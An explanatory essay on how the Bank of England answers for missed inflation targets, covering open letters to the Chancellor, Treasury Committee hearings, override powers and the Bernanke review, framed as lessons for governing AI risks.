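# What happens when an expert body misses a politically set target: explanation duties, hearings and government overrides, from central banks to AI

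## Who answers for a missed target

Governments often set a goal and let a body of appointed experts decide how to reach it. In monetary policy, the best-known case, an elected government sets a target, a measurable outcome such as prices rising by 2% a year. A central bank then raises or lowers interest rates, the instrument it controls, to meet that target. A miss is an outcome outside the permitted distance from the target. After a miss, the expert body may have to explain itself to the public, a legislature may question its head, a minister may dismiss that person, and in some countries the government may overrule the body's decisions. Central banks have worked under such rules since New Zealand's reform of 1989, so most of the evidence comes from them. That evidence is relevant to any field in which a government might copy the model, including the control of risks from AI.

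### Why governments hand over the decision

Cutting interest rates makes borrowing cheaper, so households and firms spend more and employment rises. The effect on output peaks after about a year and the effect on inflation after about two. A minister who controls the rate and faces an election next year can therefore cut it now and campaign in a strong economy, with the price rises coming after the election.

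British ministers controlled interest rates until 1997 and were slow to give up that power. As Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher repeatedly rejected her finance ministers' proposals for an independent central bank. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025) write in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* that the objection was fundamentally democratic, reflecting an unwillingness to pass control from elected politicians to unelected technocrats. They add that a "less noble" motive may have been the electoral benefit of controlling rates.

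That benefit shrinks when workers and firms expect ministers to let inflation run, because they build it into wages and prices, and the country gets the inflation without the extra output. In his speech *Remaining Anchored*, the Governor of the Bank of England, Bailey (2026), describes delegation as a "commitment device" against this because, he says, the government makes its promise of stable prices more believable by letting unelected officials set interest rates. The Labour Party made the same case in its 1997 manifesto, promising monetary decisions free from "short-term political manipulation".

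British inflation has averaged 2.5% since independence, against 7.3% between 1967 and 1997, according to *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee's announcement of a new inquiry. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of independence, because inflation had already fallen generally in the 1980s, before the new model of central banking emerged (Allen, 2022, *Models of Central Banking and the Organisation of the Bank of England*). Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness, because a public that strongly dislikes inflation may produce both an independent central bank and low inflation.

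### Choosing the target and choosing the instrument

The democratic objection is weaker if the government keeps part of the decision. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994), the economists Debelle and Fischer distinguished goal independence from instrument independence. A bank that can choose its own ultimate aims, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices, has goal independence. If it can choose the means, it has instrument independence. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose contract with the government spelled out its goals, had instrument independence but no goal independence. The US Federal Reserve, with a vague mandate, had a good deal of both. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither.

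Debelle and Fischer argued for New Zealand's combination. Bringing inflation down quickly usually reduces output and employment, and they thought a bank isolated from political pressure should not settle that trade-off alone. A clear goal set from outside also gives the public a standard for judging the bank. Their statistical evidence was weaker. Across 17 industrialised countries, inflation tended to be lower where the law named monetary stability as an objective and where the bank controlled its instruments, while the rules on appointments made no significant difference. When all three factors were included together, however, the estimated effect of the legal objective was barely larger than its standard error.

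Britain adopted this division in 1997. On 6 May, days after Labour won a general election, Gordon Brown announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Brown was Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister who heads the Treasury. The Bank of England Act 1998, in force from 1 June that year, gave the arrangement a legal basis. *The Bank of England Act* (Rodgers, 1998) explains that the Treasury defines price stability and the Bank takes the operational decisions needed to achieve it. The Treasury must publish its definition at least once every twelve months in a formal statement called the remit. The first target was 2.5%, on a price index that left out mortgage interest. *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the Chancellor again confirmed the current target, 2% on the Consumer Prices Index, in October 2026. The Monetary Policy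 Committee decides interest rates. Its nine members are the Governor, who heads the Bank, three Deputy Governors, the Bank's Chief Economist and four outsiders appointed by the Chancellor. A Treasury observer may speak at its meetings but has no vote; the government, in Allen's phrase, is "told, not asked". If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the Governor must write the Chancellor an open letter. The Treasury also has a reserve power to direct the Bank in extreme economic circumstances.

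The Bank of England told MPs that in many other countries the central bank sets the inflation target itself or jointly with the government, and that the remit is reviewed perhaps every five years (evidence summarised in Financial News, *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical*, 2026).

Even a precise target leaves the experts a choice of aims. When inflation is too high, the committee can bring it down fast and accept a deeper slowdown, or bring it down slowly and accept more inflation in the meantime. Economists often write the choice as a loss that policy should make as small as possible:

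L = (π − 2)² + λy²

Here π is inflation in per cent, y is the gap between actual output and the level the economy can sustain, and λ (lambda) is the weight on that gap. If λ is zero, only inflation counts. The larger λ is, the more slowly the committee should return inflation to 2%. The remit sets the 2% target but gives no value for λ, which is why Bailey calls it an "incomplete contract". He sees this as an advantage because the right weight depends on the kind of shock. Leaving λ open also means that the Bank keeps some of what Debelle and Fischer called goal independence, and that some misses will reflect a choice the remit allows.

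### What it means to answer for something

Answering for a missed target can mean anything from writing a letter to losing a job. In the study of public administration, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

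The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing data does not satisfy it, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consultation before a decision doesn't either, because accountability in this sense concerns what the actor has already done. Some scholars would count reporting and debate as enough, but Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is merely supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would leave out forums such as ombudsmen, who can get results without formal power to punish. The word also suggests that forums only find fault, when they often approve of what an actor did and may even reward it. The consequences can also be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* lists much the same steps and describes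 them as the usual way to break down the relationship.

The mechanisms that follow a missed target fit this sequence fairly well. An open letter provides the explanation. A parliamentary hearing brings questions, and a judgement if the committee publishes its view. Dismissal is a consequence for the person, and an override of the decision also counts as a consequence because Bovens includes a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision.

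Dismissing a governor changes who sets the next interest rate but leaves the current one in place, whereas an override changes the rate itself and can leave every official in post. After an override, the government shares responsibility for the inflation that follows. A government may also override a decision before any target has been missed, which is hard to reconcile with a view of accountability as judgment of past results.

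A government's power to overrule its central bank can matter even if it is never used. Debelle and Fischer describe a 1992 model by Susanne Lohmann in which a government can overrule a strongly inflation-averse central bank, though doing so also harms the government. In the model it never does, because the bank knows when it would be overruled and responds more vigorously to large shocks than it otherwise would. This is a theoretical result, and in practice an unused power may equally be one that nobody fears.

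### Why a miss does not prove fault

A miss starts the process, but it is weak evidence that the expert body did anything wrong. Inflation in a given month depends on interest-rate decisions made a year or two earlier, shocks since then, and the actions of others, including the government.

In February 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to fall to around 2% from April. War in the Middle East then restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil and gas. Average petrol prices in Britain rose from 130 pence a litre in February to about 157 in April, and diesel from 141 to 190. Inflation rose from 3.0% in February to 3.3% in March, more than one percentage point above the target. On 30 April the Governor sent the Chancellor the required letter, which is the source of these figures (Bailey, 2026).

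No interest-rate decision after the outbreak of war could have prevented this. Rates take about two years to affect inflation, so a rise to offset higher fuel prices in March 2026 would have had to come in the spring of 2024, when nobody could have known that it would be needed. Bailey argues that a rise made after the shock hits may take effect only once it has passed, and then push inflation below the target while reducing output. Even if rates worked faster, the Bank could not make oil cheaper and would have to hold down other prices by weakening the rest of the economy.

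Bailey sets out the limits of this argument using λ, the weight on output. He says it should be high for the direct effect of fuel prices, moderate when firms pass their energy costs on to customers, and low if workers start seeking higher wages and businesses start raising prices because they expect inflation to last. The committee voted eight to one in April to keep its rate at 3.75% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, 2026). It raised the rate to 4% in November (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026).

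The war accounted for only part of the miss. Inflation in March was 1.3 points above target, and energy directly contributed only 0.3 points. Services prices were rising by 4.5% a year, too fast to be consistent with the target, and the committee's own decisions in 2024 and 2025 may be partly responsible. The committee had no control over the unusually large 2025 rises in water bills and vehicle excise duty (a government tax), which were still in the annual figure. Ministers can also lower inflation. The Chancellor's reply to the Governor, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), attributes a forecast 0.4-point cut in that year's inflation to a package that included a freeze on rail fares and £150 off energy bills. The reply also makes the committee responsible for returning inflation to 2%, but that does not establish who caused the miss.

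How far a miss should count against a body depends on how often a competent one would miss anyway. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank, estimated that inflation would be more than a percentage point from target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, Financial News reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a good committee misses half the time and a poor one 70% of the time. An observer who thought the two equally likely should, after one miss, put the chance that the committee is poor at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or 58%, which hardly justifies dismissal. Bean's estimate proved much too high for the calm years, as ten years passed before the first open letter. If the two rates were 10% and 30%, the same miss would raise the chance to 75%. A forum therefore needs some idea of how large the shocks were before it can judge a body by a miss.

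A run of misses is better evidence than a single miss, but not by as much as a simple count suggests. Inflation in Britain has been above target for most of the last five years, but months that share a cause, such as one jump in energy prices, are closer to a single observation than to a dozen. A long overshoot also gives the forum more of the committee's response to examine. The forum can ask what the committee knew and expected at each meeting, and whether it acted on that. It can't answer these questions about conduct from the inflation figure alone.

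There is still a case for penalising misses without establishing fault. Debelle and Fischer distinguish two kinds of accountability: having to justify one's behaviour and being penalised for bad outcomes. They cite a 1993 model by Carl Walsh in which the central banker cares about inflation and output just as society does, but loses pay in proportion to the inflation rate. The banker loses money even when inflation is due to bad luck, but the deduction removes the temptation to let inflation rise, and the banker still cushions output when a shock arrives.

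The conditions are demanding. The salary must be high enough that somebody will accept the risk, and the government must know the banker's preferences, or it may end up with less inflation than society wants. Debelle and Fischer note that in practice the fine may take the form of dismissal. Dismissal is not proportional to the size of the miss, so a governor who will lose the post at a fixed threshold has a reason to raise rates hard as inflation approaches it, whatever the cause. In an energy shock, much of that effort would take effect too late to save the governor's job but would still hurt the economy.

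## The Bank of England's open letter

When UK inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the Governor of the Bank of England explains the miss in an open letter to the Chancellor, who writes back. This is a much milder consequence than dismissal, since the Governor stays in office and the Monetary Policy Committee still sets interest rates.

### What the rule requires

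HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists five things that the Governor should set out:

- the outlook for inflation and the reasons it has moved away from the target
- what the committee is doing in response
- the horizon, meaning the time over which the committee thinks it right to return inflation to the target
- the trade-off the committee has made between inflation and the stability of output, in deciding how large and how long the deviation should be
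- how this approach meets the government's monetary policy objectives

Any account of a miss would cover its causes and the response. Explaining the horizon and the trade-off requires more of the Governor, because both concern the choice that the remit leaves to the committee. A Governor who gave a date for inflation's return to 2%, and said how much more output would have been lost by returning sooner, would come close to revealing λ, the weight the committee puts on output.

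The Bank of England Act 1998 requires an annual remit, as HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit* explains, but the duty to send an open letter appears only in the remit, not in the Act. In *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, Rachel Reeves (2024), then Chancellor, told the Governor, "I shall expect you to send an open letter to me". The Chancellor, who receives the letter, can therefore change its trigger, contents or timing without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

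Chancellors have changed the letter's timing since 1997. The first open letter, in April 2007, came out on the same day as the inflation figure it explained. In March 2013 George Osborne, then Chancellor, delayed publication so that the letter would appear alongside the minutes of the committee's next meeting. He also added a fifth item to the letter's contents, the trade-off between inflation and output. The Treasury argues that the committee needs time to weigh the trade-offs and form a strategy, and that having a strategy makes the exchange more meaningful.

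There is an exception when the Office for National Statistics releases an inflation figure after a committee meeting has begun but before the minutes appear. The Governor then has seven days from the release. Financial News reports that the remit Chancellor John Healey issued in October 2026 keeps both timing rules. It also keeps a requirement from 1997 that the Governor must write again if inflation is still more than one point from the target after three months.

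The thresholds only mark the points at which Reeves wants an explanation. In her words, they "do not define a target range". If inflation is 2.9%, the committee doesn't have to write a letter, but it is still supposed to bring inflation down to 2%.

### Ten years without a letter

Charlie Bean's 1998 estimate, that inflation would be more than a point from the target 40% to 60% of the time, suggested that Governors would be writing constantly. It also implies a figure for how much inflation would vary. Suppose that inflation follows a normal distribution centred on 2%, with a standard deviation of σ percentage points. The probability that a given reading is more than one point away is

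P = 2 × [1 − Φ(1/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. If P is 40%, 1/σ is 0.84 and σ is about 1.2 points. If P is 60%, 1/σ is 0.52 and σ is about 1.9 points.

In fact, nearly ten years passed before Mervyn King, then Governor, wrote the first letter, about inflation of 3.1% in March 2007. Successive twelve-month inflation rates share eleven months of price changes, so it would be unfair to Bean to count 120 separate chances of a miss. Even if each year counts as only one chance, the probability of ten years without a miss is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, on his lower figure and 0.4¹⁰, or 0.01%, on his higher one. Inflation must have been much steadier than he expected. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a reading would cross the threshold 4.6% of the time, and the probability of ten years without a miss would be about 63%.

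Some of this steadiness was luck. Cheap manufactured imports held down the price of goods for much of the period, and Britain had no energy shock on the scale of the 1970s. Policy probably helped too. When firms and workers expect inflation of about 2%, a rise in one set of prices is less likely to spread into wages and other prices. An estimate made in 1998 had to rely on data from before the Bank's independence, so it could easily miss this effect. The economist Jagjit Chadha told a UK Parliament committee that the Monetary Policy Committee had hit its target until the inflation crisis largely caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That record is consistent with a good committee, but also with an average one in a quiet decade.

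The Bank of England lists four exchanges of letters in 2016, all about inflation that was too low. Inflation later surged, peaking at 11.1% in October 2022, 9.1 points above the target. Even with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, a normal distribution centred on the target would produce a reading that high only about once in a million. In *Time to restore true independence to the Bank of England*, a 2025 opinion article written as inflation was rising again, Eida counts only three months since July 2022 in which inflation was at or below 2%.

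So the normal distribution is a poor description of inflation over the whole period. Inflation has long calm spells and occasional violent ones, so the letters come in clusters. In a calm spell a letter is worth noticing, because the trigger is quite sensitive to drift. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points and average inflation rises from 2% to 2.5%, the share of readings that cross the threshold rises from 4.6% to 16%. In 2022 a letter could only confirm what the public already knew, and it still had to cover the same five items at 11.1% as it would at 3.1%.

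### The letters of 2024 to 2026

The table lists the most recent exchanges, based on notices by HM Treasury (2024, 2025) and the letters themselves. In all six, the Chancellor replied on the day of the Governor's letter.

| Trigger month | Inflation | Date of letter | Days from end of month to letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3.4% | 21 March 2024 | 21 |
| April 2025 | 3.5% | 19 June 2025 | 50 |
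| July 2025 | 3.8% | 18 September 2025 | 49 |
| October 2025 | 3.6% | 18 December 2025 | 48 |
| March 2026 | 3.3% | 30 April 2026 | 30 |
| August 2026 | 3.1% | 17 September 2026 | 17 |

The statisticians publish each month's inflation figure about three weeks into the next month, and the rest of the delay is the wait for a committee meeting. That wait can be long, because the committee now meets eight times a year instead of monthly. The three letters of 2025 each came about four weeks after the figure that triggered them, and the letter of April 2026 came after eight days. In September 2026 the figure came out the day before the interest-rate announcement, and the letter followed the next day.

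After a long wait, the letter can concern a figure that is already out of date. Inflation of 3.6% in October 2025 triggered the December letter, but the November figure of 3.2% was out by the time Governor Andrew Bailey wrote it. He opened with the November figure, and Reeves replied about October's. Inflation then rose to 3.4% in December, as Bailey (2026) noted in his annual report, but this did not trigger a new letter. The trigger months in 2025 were April, July and October, three months apart, so the next reading that could trigger a letter was January's, which Bank staff expected to be about 3%.

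A difference of 0.1 percentage points can decide whether a letter is due. Inflation of 3.0% in February 2026 did not require a letter because it was not more than one point above the target, but 3.1% in August did. Statistical errors can be that large. The April 2025 figure of 3.5% was 0.1 points too high because of faulty data on vehicle excise duty, as the Chancellor acknowledged in a reply published by HM Treasury. A letter was still due then, because 3.4% was also well over the threshold. In August 2026, an error of the same size would have created or prevented a letter.

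### The exchange of April 2026

The war in the Middle East gave the committee a strong excuse for missing the target in March 2026, and in the letter of 30 April Bailey (2026) spends most of four pages on causes and the outlook. Much of this is informative. Petrol prices moved first, he explains, because pump prices follow the oil price quickly. But energy suppliers buy gas weeks or months before they use it, and the regulator Ofgem takes those purchases into account when it caps household bills. Household gas and electricity therefore accounted for little of March's figure, though he expected the cap to rise significantly in July and October. He also expected the war to affect food prices. World agricultural prices had risen by 4.5% since the conflict began, and large quantities of the urea, ammonia and sulphur used in fertiliser had been passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

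Bailey is less exact about the part of the miss that had nothing to do with the war. Energy directly accounted for only 0.3 of the 1.3 points. He writes that services inflation contributed "materially" to the overshoot but gives no number, as he had in earlier letters. In September 2025 he attributed about 1 point of a 1.8-point overshoot to services and 0.4 points to food (Bailey, 2025). In December he attributed 0.3 points of a 1.2-point overshoot to food and about 0.4 to administered prices, such as water charges and vehicle excise duty (Bailey, 2025). Readers would have needed the same breakdown for April to judge how much of the miss the committee might have prevented.

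Bank staff expected inflation to average 3.1% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.3% in the third, 1.4 points more than they had forecast in February, and then to rise somewhat further. They expected services inflation to fall to 3.8% by September. Both measures were a little lower than forecast, at least at first. Inflation was 2.9% in July and 3.1% in August, and services inflation had already fallen to 3.4% (Alencar, 2026, *Inflation inches higher ahead of interest rates decision*). Government measures may explain part of the difference, since Healey cited a tax cut on electricity bills and a £2 cap on bus fares.

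Bailey answers the question of what the committee was doing by reporting that it voted to keep Bank Rate, the interest rate it sets, at 3.75%, and that it "stands ready to act as necessary". He doesn't mention that one of the nine members voted against keeping the rate unchanged.

Bailey says much less about the horizon for returning inflation to target. He writes that policy will return it to 2% "sustainably in the medium term" and lists what the committee considers when it chooses a horizon: the nature and persistence of the shocks, how fast Bank Rate affects the economy, the economy's structure and people's expectations of inflation. He does not say which horizon it chose. The committee had worked through three scenarios for energy prices, and Bailey could have given a rough date for the return to target under each, but the letter has none.

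The letter doesn't state the trade-off explicitly either. Bailey notes that shocks will sometimes push inflation off target and that policy should help to sustain growth and employment. He adds that a weak economy would probably limit second-round effects, the wage and price rises that follow when people react to the first increase. But he doesn't say how much a faster return to 2% would have reduced output or employment, or why the committee judged that reduction too large. His speech *Remaining Anchored* does explain when the weight on output should be high and when it should be low. The Bank was also plainer in its evidence to MPs in December 2026, where it wrote that trying to offset the direct effect of an energy shock immediately could cause "undesirable volatility in output" while doing little about the cause of the higher prices (quoted in Financial News). A sentence like that, with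 a number, would have met the requirement in April.

The letter restates the government's objectives and asserts that policy serves them. The Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026), the web page that carries both letters, describes the Governor's task as explaining why inflation has moved away from the target and what the Bank is doing about it. Like the letter, this description leaves out the horizon and the trade-off.

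The Chancellor contributes even less to the exchange. Under the remit, she uses her reply to confirm whether the committee has struck an appropriate balance. In the reply HM Treasury published on 30 April, Reeves acknowledged the new forecast and expressed support for the committee's independence. Most of the rest is about the government: lower borrowing, over £50 million for people who heat with oil, a rise from 45% to 55% in a levy on electricity generators' exceptional revenues, and work with the United States to calm the conflict. She thanked the committee for its work but neither endorsed nor questioned its decision to hold the rate.

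A Chancellor has reason to avoid the subject, because criticism would look like pressure on an independent committee and approval would make it harder to blame the committee later. Reeves had been warmer in December 2025, when the committee cut its rate. In that reply, also published by HM Treasury, she called the cut "welcome news" for people taking out mortgages. Two replies are too few to show a bias towards cuts.

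### Do the letters matter?

The repetition in the letters supports the view that they are a ritual. The passage about the horizon is almost word for word the same in September 2025, December 2025 and April 2026. The committee held its rate at 4% in September, cut it to 3.75% in December, and held it again in April after a war had overturned its forecast. Because the passage fits all three decisions, it cannot explain why the committee made any of them. The Chancellor's replies in December and April also both say that the government "respects and fully supports the independence of the MPC". The replies come on the same day as the letters, so the Chancellor cannot take account of how economists or MPs respond to the Governor's explanation.

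The passages on policy did change, however, as the Bank responded to events. In September 2025 Bailey described a "gradual and careful approach" to easing and announced that the Bank would cut its holdings of government bonds by £70 billion over a year. By December he thought Bank Rate would probably keep falling, though further cuts would be a closer call. He did not mention further cuts in the April letter.

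The December letter is the best evidence that the duty can be useful, because the committee was cutting interest rates with inflation 1.2 points above the target and needed to explain why. Bailey argued that inflation had fallen more than the committee expected, that measures in the Budget would lower it by about another half a point in the second quarter of 2026, and that it would be close to 2% from April. He also named the risks on both sides, including that recent high inflation might still be affecting wages and prices. Four months later he had to explain why his public prediction for April had failed. His previous forecast was more accurate. In September he had expected inflation to peak at 4.0%, and it peaked at 3.8%. The Chancellor's September reply, published by HM Treasury, cited a forecast of 3.6% for the end of the year, and the December figure was 3.4%.

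Much of this would become public without the letter. The committee publishes minutes of every meeting and a quarterly report with forecasts, and the remit asks it to cover the same five points in its communications even when no letter is due. The letter adds a named signatory and fixed headings, so readers can compare each explanation with the last. The Bank also has no say in when a letter is due, so it cannot skip an embarrassing quarter.

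There is little evidence that the letters affect markets or the public's expectations of inflation. HM Treasury defends the system on principle, writing that it believes the system provides "a formal mechanism of transparency and accountability", and cites no measured effect. The effect is difficult to measure because the letter usually comes out with the interest-rate decision and the minutes, and nobody can tell which of them moved bond prices. The early letters had the same problem because they came out with the inflation figure. A cleaner test would compare inflation readings on either side of the threshold. Inflation of 3.0% and inflation of 3.1% are nearly the same economic news, but only the higher figure requires a letter. If letters steady expectations, surveys of expected inflation should move differently after the two readings. However, Britain has had few readings so close to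 the threshold, and the surveys are too noisy to show a small effect.

The committee's rate decisions are rougher evidence, but they suggest that the prospect of another letter has little influence on interest rates. If Governors found the letters painful, the committee would raise rates to avoid them. Yet it cut its rate in December 2025 while a letter was due. In April 2026 it expected inflation of 3.3% in the third quarter and more in the fourth, which meant more letters, and it still held its rate. People who worry about rash responses to fuel shocks will see this as a merit, while it is the main objection of those who think the committee has been too relaxed about inflation. Eida argues that the Bank is no longer held directly responsible for inflation. City AM's *It’s time to revisit Bank of England independence*, another opinion article, calls for clear penalties for collective failures,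 possibly including the removal of the Governor or committee members.

Another weakness of the trigger, which harsher penalties would make worse, is that it depends on past inflation, while interest rates mainly affect inflation a year or two ahead. A committee that forecast 4% inflation in two years' time and did nothing about it would not have to write a letter until the figures were published, when it would be too late to correct the mistake. In December 2025, by contrast, the letter came due when the committee thought the problem was nearly over.

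In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, published on 2 December 2026, the Bank described open letters as relatively uncommon in other countries, Financial News reports. It did not ask to abolish them, but was open to improving how the framework operates while preserving its essential principles. The rarity of open letters may be weak evidence about whether they work. Writing to a minister to explain a miss is less natural where a central bank sets its own target or agrees it with the government than in Britain, where the minister alone sets it.

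The Chancellor could ask the Governor for a range of dates by which the committee expects inflation to return to 2%, and a forecast of output if it returned sooner. This would improve the letter without legislation, because the duty to write it is in the remit. The committee already works with scenarios, so it could probably produce both. The Bank might reasonably object that the public would treat the dates as promises, when in April 2026 they would have depended mostly on how long a war lasted. But a range that widened with the uncertainty would still have given the Chancellor more information than "the medium term".

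## Parliamentary hearings and outside reviews of the Bank of England

The Governor decides what goes into an open letter, but MPs choose the questions at a parliamentary hearing, where other members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) have to defend their own votes. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of the Treasury and the Bank, does most of this questioning.

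### How MPs question the rate-setters

About four times a year, the Treasury Committee questions four MPC members on the latest Monetary Policy Report. The Governor usually comes with another senior Bank official and two of the external members. *Bank of England Monetary Policy Reports* (2025), the committee's series of transcripts from these sessions, shows that two Deputy Governors and two external members came without him in December 2025.

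Each member also sends MPs a written annual report explaining their votes. Bailey (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Committee*, and Taylor (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, each dated their report eleven days before giving evidence, which gave MPs time to prepare questions from it. In February 2026 the chair, Meg Hillier, cited a passage in which Megan Greene, an external member, said she wanted households and firms to lower their inflation expectations, then asked her why she kept voting to hold rates.

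The Treasury Committee also holds a hearing on each new MPC member, according to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023). The Treasury Committee cannot veto an appointment. The Chancellor had already reappointed Swati Dhingra, an external member, when she came before MPs in June 2025, and the MPs combined her hearing with a regular session on interest rates. Her colleagues had outvoted her at 16 of her 21 meetings, as Hillier noted in the Treasury Committee's transcript.

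The Treasury Committee also cannot change an interest rate or remove an MPC member. It can publish a critical report. In one from the last Parliament, it called the Bank's programme of selling government bonds a "leap in the dark", but the Bank continued to sell them.

### An exchange about five years of misses

On 3 September 2025, Harriett Baldwin, a former chair of the Treasury Committee, told Governor Andrew Bailey that her constituents were paying 28% more for the same basket of goods than five years earlier. Inflation at the target would have raised the basket's price by just over 10%. She asked him to identify the MPC's worst judgement calls in that time.

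Prices rose 28% over five years, an average of 5.1% a year, which left them about 16% higher than steady 2% inflation would have. This gap is a harsher measure than the one in the remit, which sets a target of 2% for future inflation and does not require the MPC to reverse past overshoots. But it fairly describes what the misses cost households.

Bailey offered "an answer that looks at the shocks that we have had". Baldwin objected that gas prices were back to where they had been before Russia invaded Ukraine. Bailey replied that nobody could have forecast the pandemic, or forecast the war far enough ahead. An apparent fall in Britain's supply of workers after the pandemic did make him reflect, because it was unusual among comparable countries and had contributed to inflation. He admitted that he still didn't really understand the fall, but said other forecasters had missed it too (all from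 the Treasury Committee's September transcript).

That was a real concession about the economy, but Baldwin had asked about decisions, and she moved on to the previous year's Budget without pressing him. An MP could have asked the obvious follow-up, whether the MPC had waited too long to raise rates given what it knew in 2021. The Bank forecast that year that above-target inflation would be "transitory", an error the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee had already blamed partly on a lack of challenge to the Bank's models and forecasts. Financial News reports that the MPC had raised its rate only twice by the time of the invasion in February 2022, and inflation peaked eight months later.

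Baldwin got further on the Budget by asking about it repeatedly. The October 2024 Budget raised employers' national insurance contributions, a tax on payrolls, and the minimum wage also rose sharply. In November 2024 Bailey listed five ways firms might respond: higher prices, fewer jobs, smaller pay rises, thinner profits or better productivity. In September 2025 he said firms had first accepted thinner profits and were now adjusting jobs, hours and pay. In February 2026 Baldwin asked Huw Pill, the Bank's Chief Economist, to quantify the effect on inflation. Pill said probably about half of the recent rise came from costs of this kind.

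Pill would not do the same for jobs. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, had predicted a loss of 50,000, and Baldwin asked whether the true figure was higher or lower. Pill conceded only that it was not zero. When she told him that making such judgements was his job, he answered that his job was to get inflation to 2%, according to the Treasury Committee's February transcript. After three hearings over fifteen months, the committee had obtained one rough figure.

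### Expertise and consequences

Critics of the hearings doubt that MPs know enough to test the Bank. Martin Wolf, the economics commentator, told the Lords committee that he did not see Parliament producing "detailed, potent, credible analysis" of the Bank's decisions. But Ed Balls, who worked on the 1997 reforms as Gordon Brown's adviser, thought scrutiny had become much more effective over 30 years.

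The format helps explain Wolf's impression. In each of the five sessions from June 2025 to May 2026, nine to eleven MPs asked 46 to 76 numbered questions, or about five to seven each. The May 2026 session covered jet fuel, price caps on food, youth unemployment, artificial intelligence, steel tariffs and hedge funds. An MP who has six questions and constituents to consider is unlikely to use them all on one interest-rate decision from 2021.

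The hearings are better at explaining recent decisions, partly because several members answer separately. Bailey's open letter of April 2026 did not explain how the MPC had weighed inflation against output. Three weeks later Dhingra told MPs that the trade-off had become much sharper than in 2022 because the economy was weaker and interest rates were already higher, so tightening further in a severe scenario would harm the economy much more. Bailey explained that markets had stopped expecting rate cuts, which had raised mortgage rates and in effect tightened policy without a vote (Treasury Committee, May 2026). Neither estimated the lost output, but both answers would have improved the letter.

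MPs also asked whether the members' split over the July 2026 decision reflected disagreement about the economy or only about how much risk to take. A disagreement about risk is close to a disagreement about λ, the weight on output. Greene, who had voted for a rise, said that members largely shared a framework but had different starting points. She had been worried about households' inflation expectations even before the war, according to Scottish Financial News' *Andrew Bailey warns inflation risks are "on the upside"*. She also thought it better to act early and correct course than to wait for proof and then raise rates sharply.

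Defenders of the hearings argue that having to answer individually on the record disciplines members. The vote of August 2025 offers some support for this. Four members wanted to cut the rate by a quarter of a point, four wanted to hold it, and Alan Taylor wanted to cut it by half a point. Bailey called a second vote, in which Taylor joined those who favoured the smaller cut. A month later Taylor told MPs he had realised before the vote that he would look most "out of line" when inflation peaked, which was about then. He had voted for the larger cut anyway, knowing he would have to defend it, and he gave his reasons at length, mainly that pay settlements were falling. The Chancellor reappointed Dhingra after so many dissents, which suggests that disagreeing with the majority carries little penalty.

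The record also lets MPs compare what a member says at different hearings. On 24 February 2026 Bailey told MPs that it was reasonable to expect inflation around the target in the April figure. War broke out four days later. When he returned on 20 May, the day that figure came out, he raised the prediction himself and argued that it had been sound when he made it. *Inflation peak could be lower if energy prices hold, says Bailey* (Ingham, 2026) reports that in November he told MPs inflation would peak at a lower level if oil and gas prices held, and they can check that prediction too. This discipline is mild, since nothing further happens to a witness who explains poorly. The penalties for missed targets that City AM proposes would strengthen it, but members who feared for their jobs would also have more reason to be guarded.

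Individual votes are weaker evidence about groupthink, the tendency of a close group to share unexamined assumptions. In June 2025 the MP Bobby Dean pointed out that Bank officials tended to vote together and that Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden had sided with the majority every time. Breeden replied that the majority was a "broad church" whose members had different reasons. Bailey said the split votes showed there was no groupthink. But members can disagree about how much to cut interest rates while relying on the same faulty model, and few MPs are equipped to find the fault.

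### The Bernanke review

In June 2023 David Roberts, who chaired the Bank of England's board, the Court of Directors, told the Treasury Committee that there would be an external review of the Bank's forecasting. The Court commissioned the review, according to the chairman of the Lords committee in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024). Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led it with support from the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office.

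The peers had already heard about possible problems with the standard models. These models assume that people expect inflation to return to target, and that this expectation helps to bring it back, so they rarely forecast that policy will fail. Bailey told the peers that the Bank's model, without adjustment, would have shown inflation falling rapidly to well below 2%, so the MPC had used its judgement to adjust the forecast.

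Bernanke found that the MPC's forecasts were about as accurate as those of other central banks and private forecasters in Britain. This counts against the idea that the MPC was unusually incompetent and suggests that the shocks were hard for anyone to foresee. But the forecasters could all have made the same mistake, as the peers suspected when they wrote of complacency among all the major central banks.

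His twelve recommendations, published in April 2024, covered the Bank's tools, its forecasting process and its communication with the public. He wanted the Bank to replace outdated software and overhaul its main model. He also advised the MPC to rely less on a single central forecast, publish alternative scenarios, and drop its fan charts, the shaded diagrams that show a range of possible outcomes. The Bank accepted all twelve and told MPs in December 2026 that it was still implementing them.

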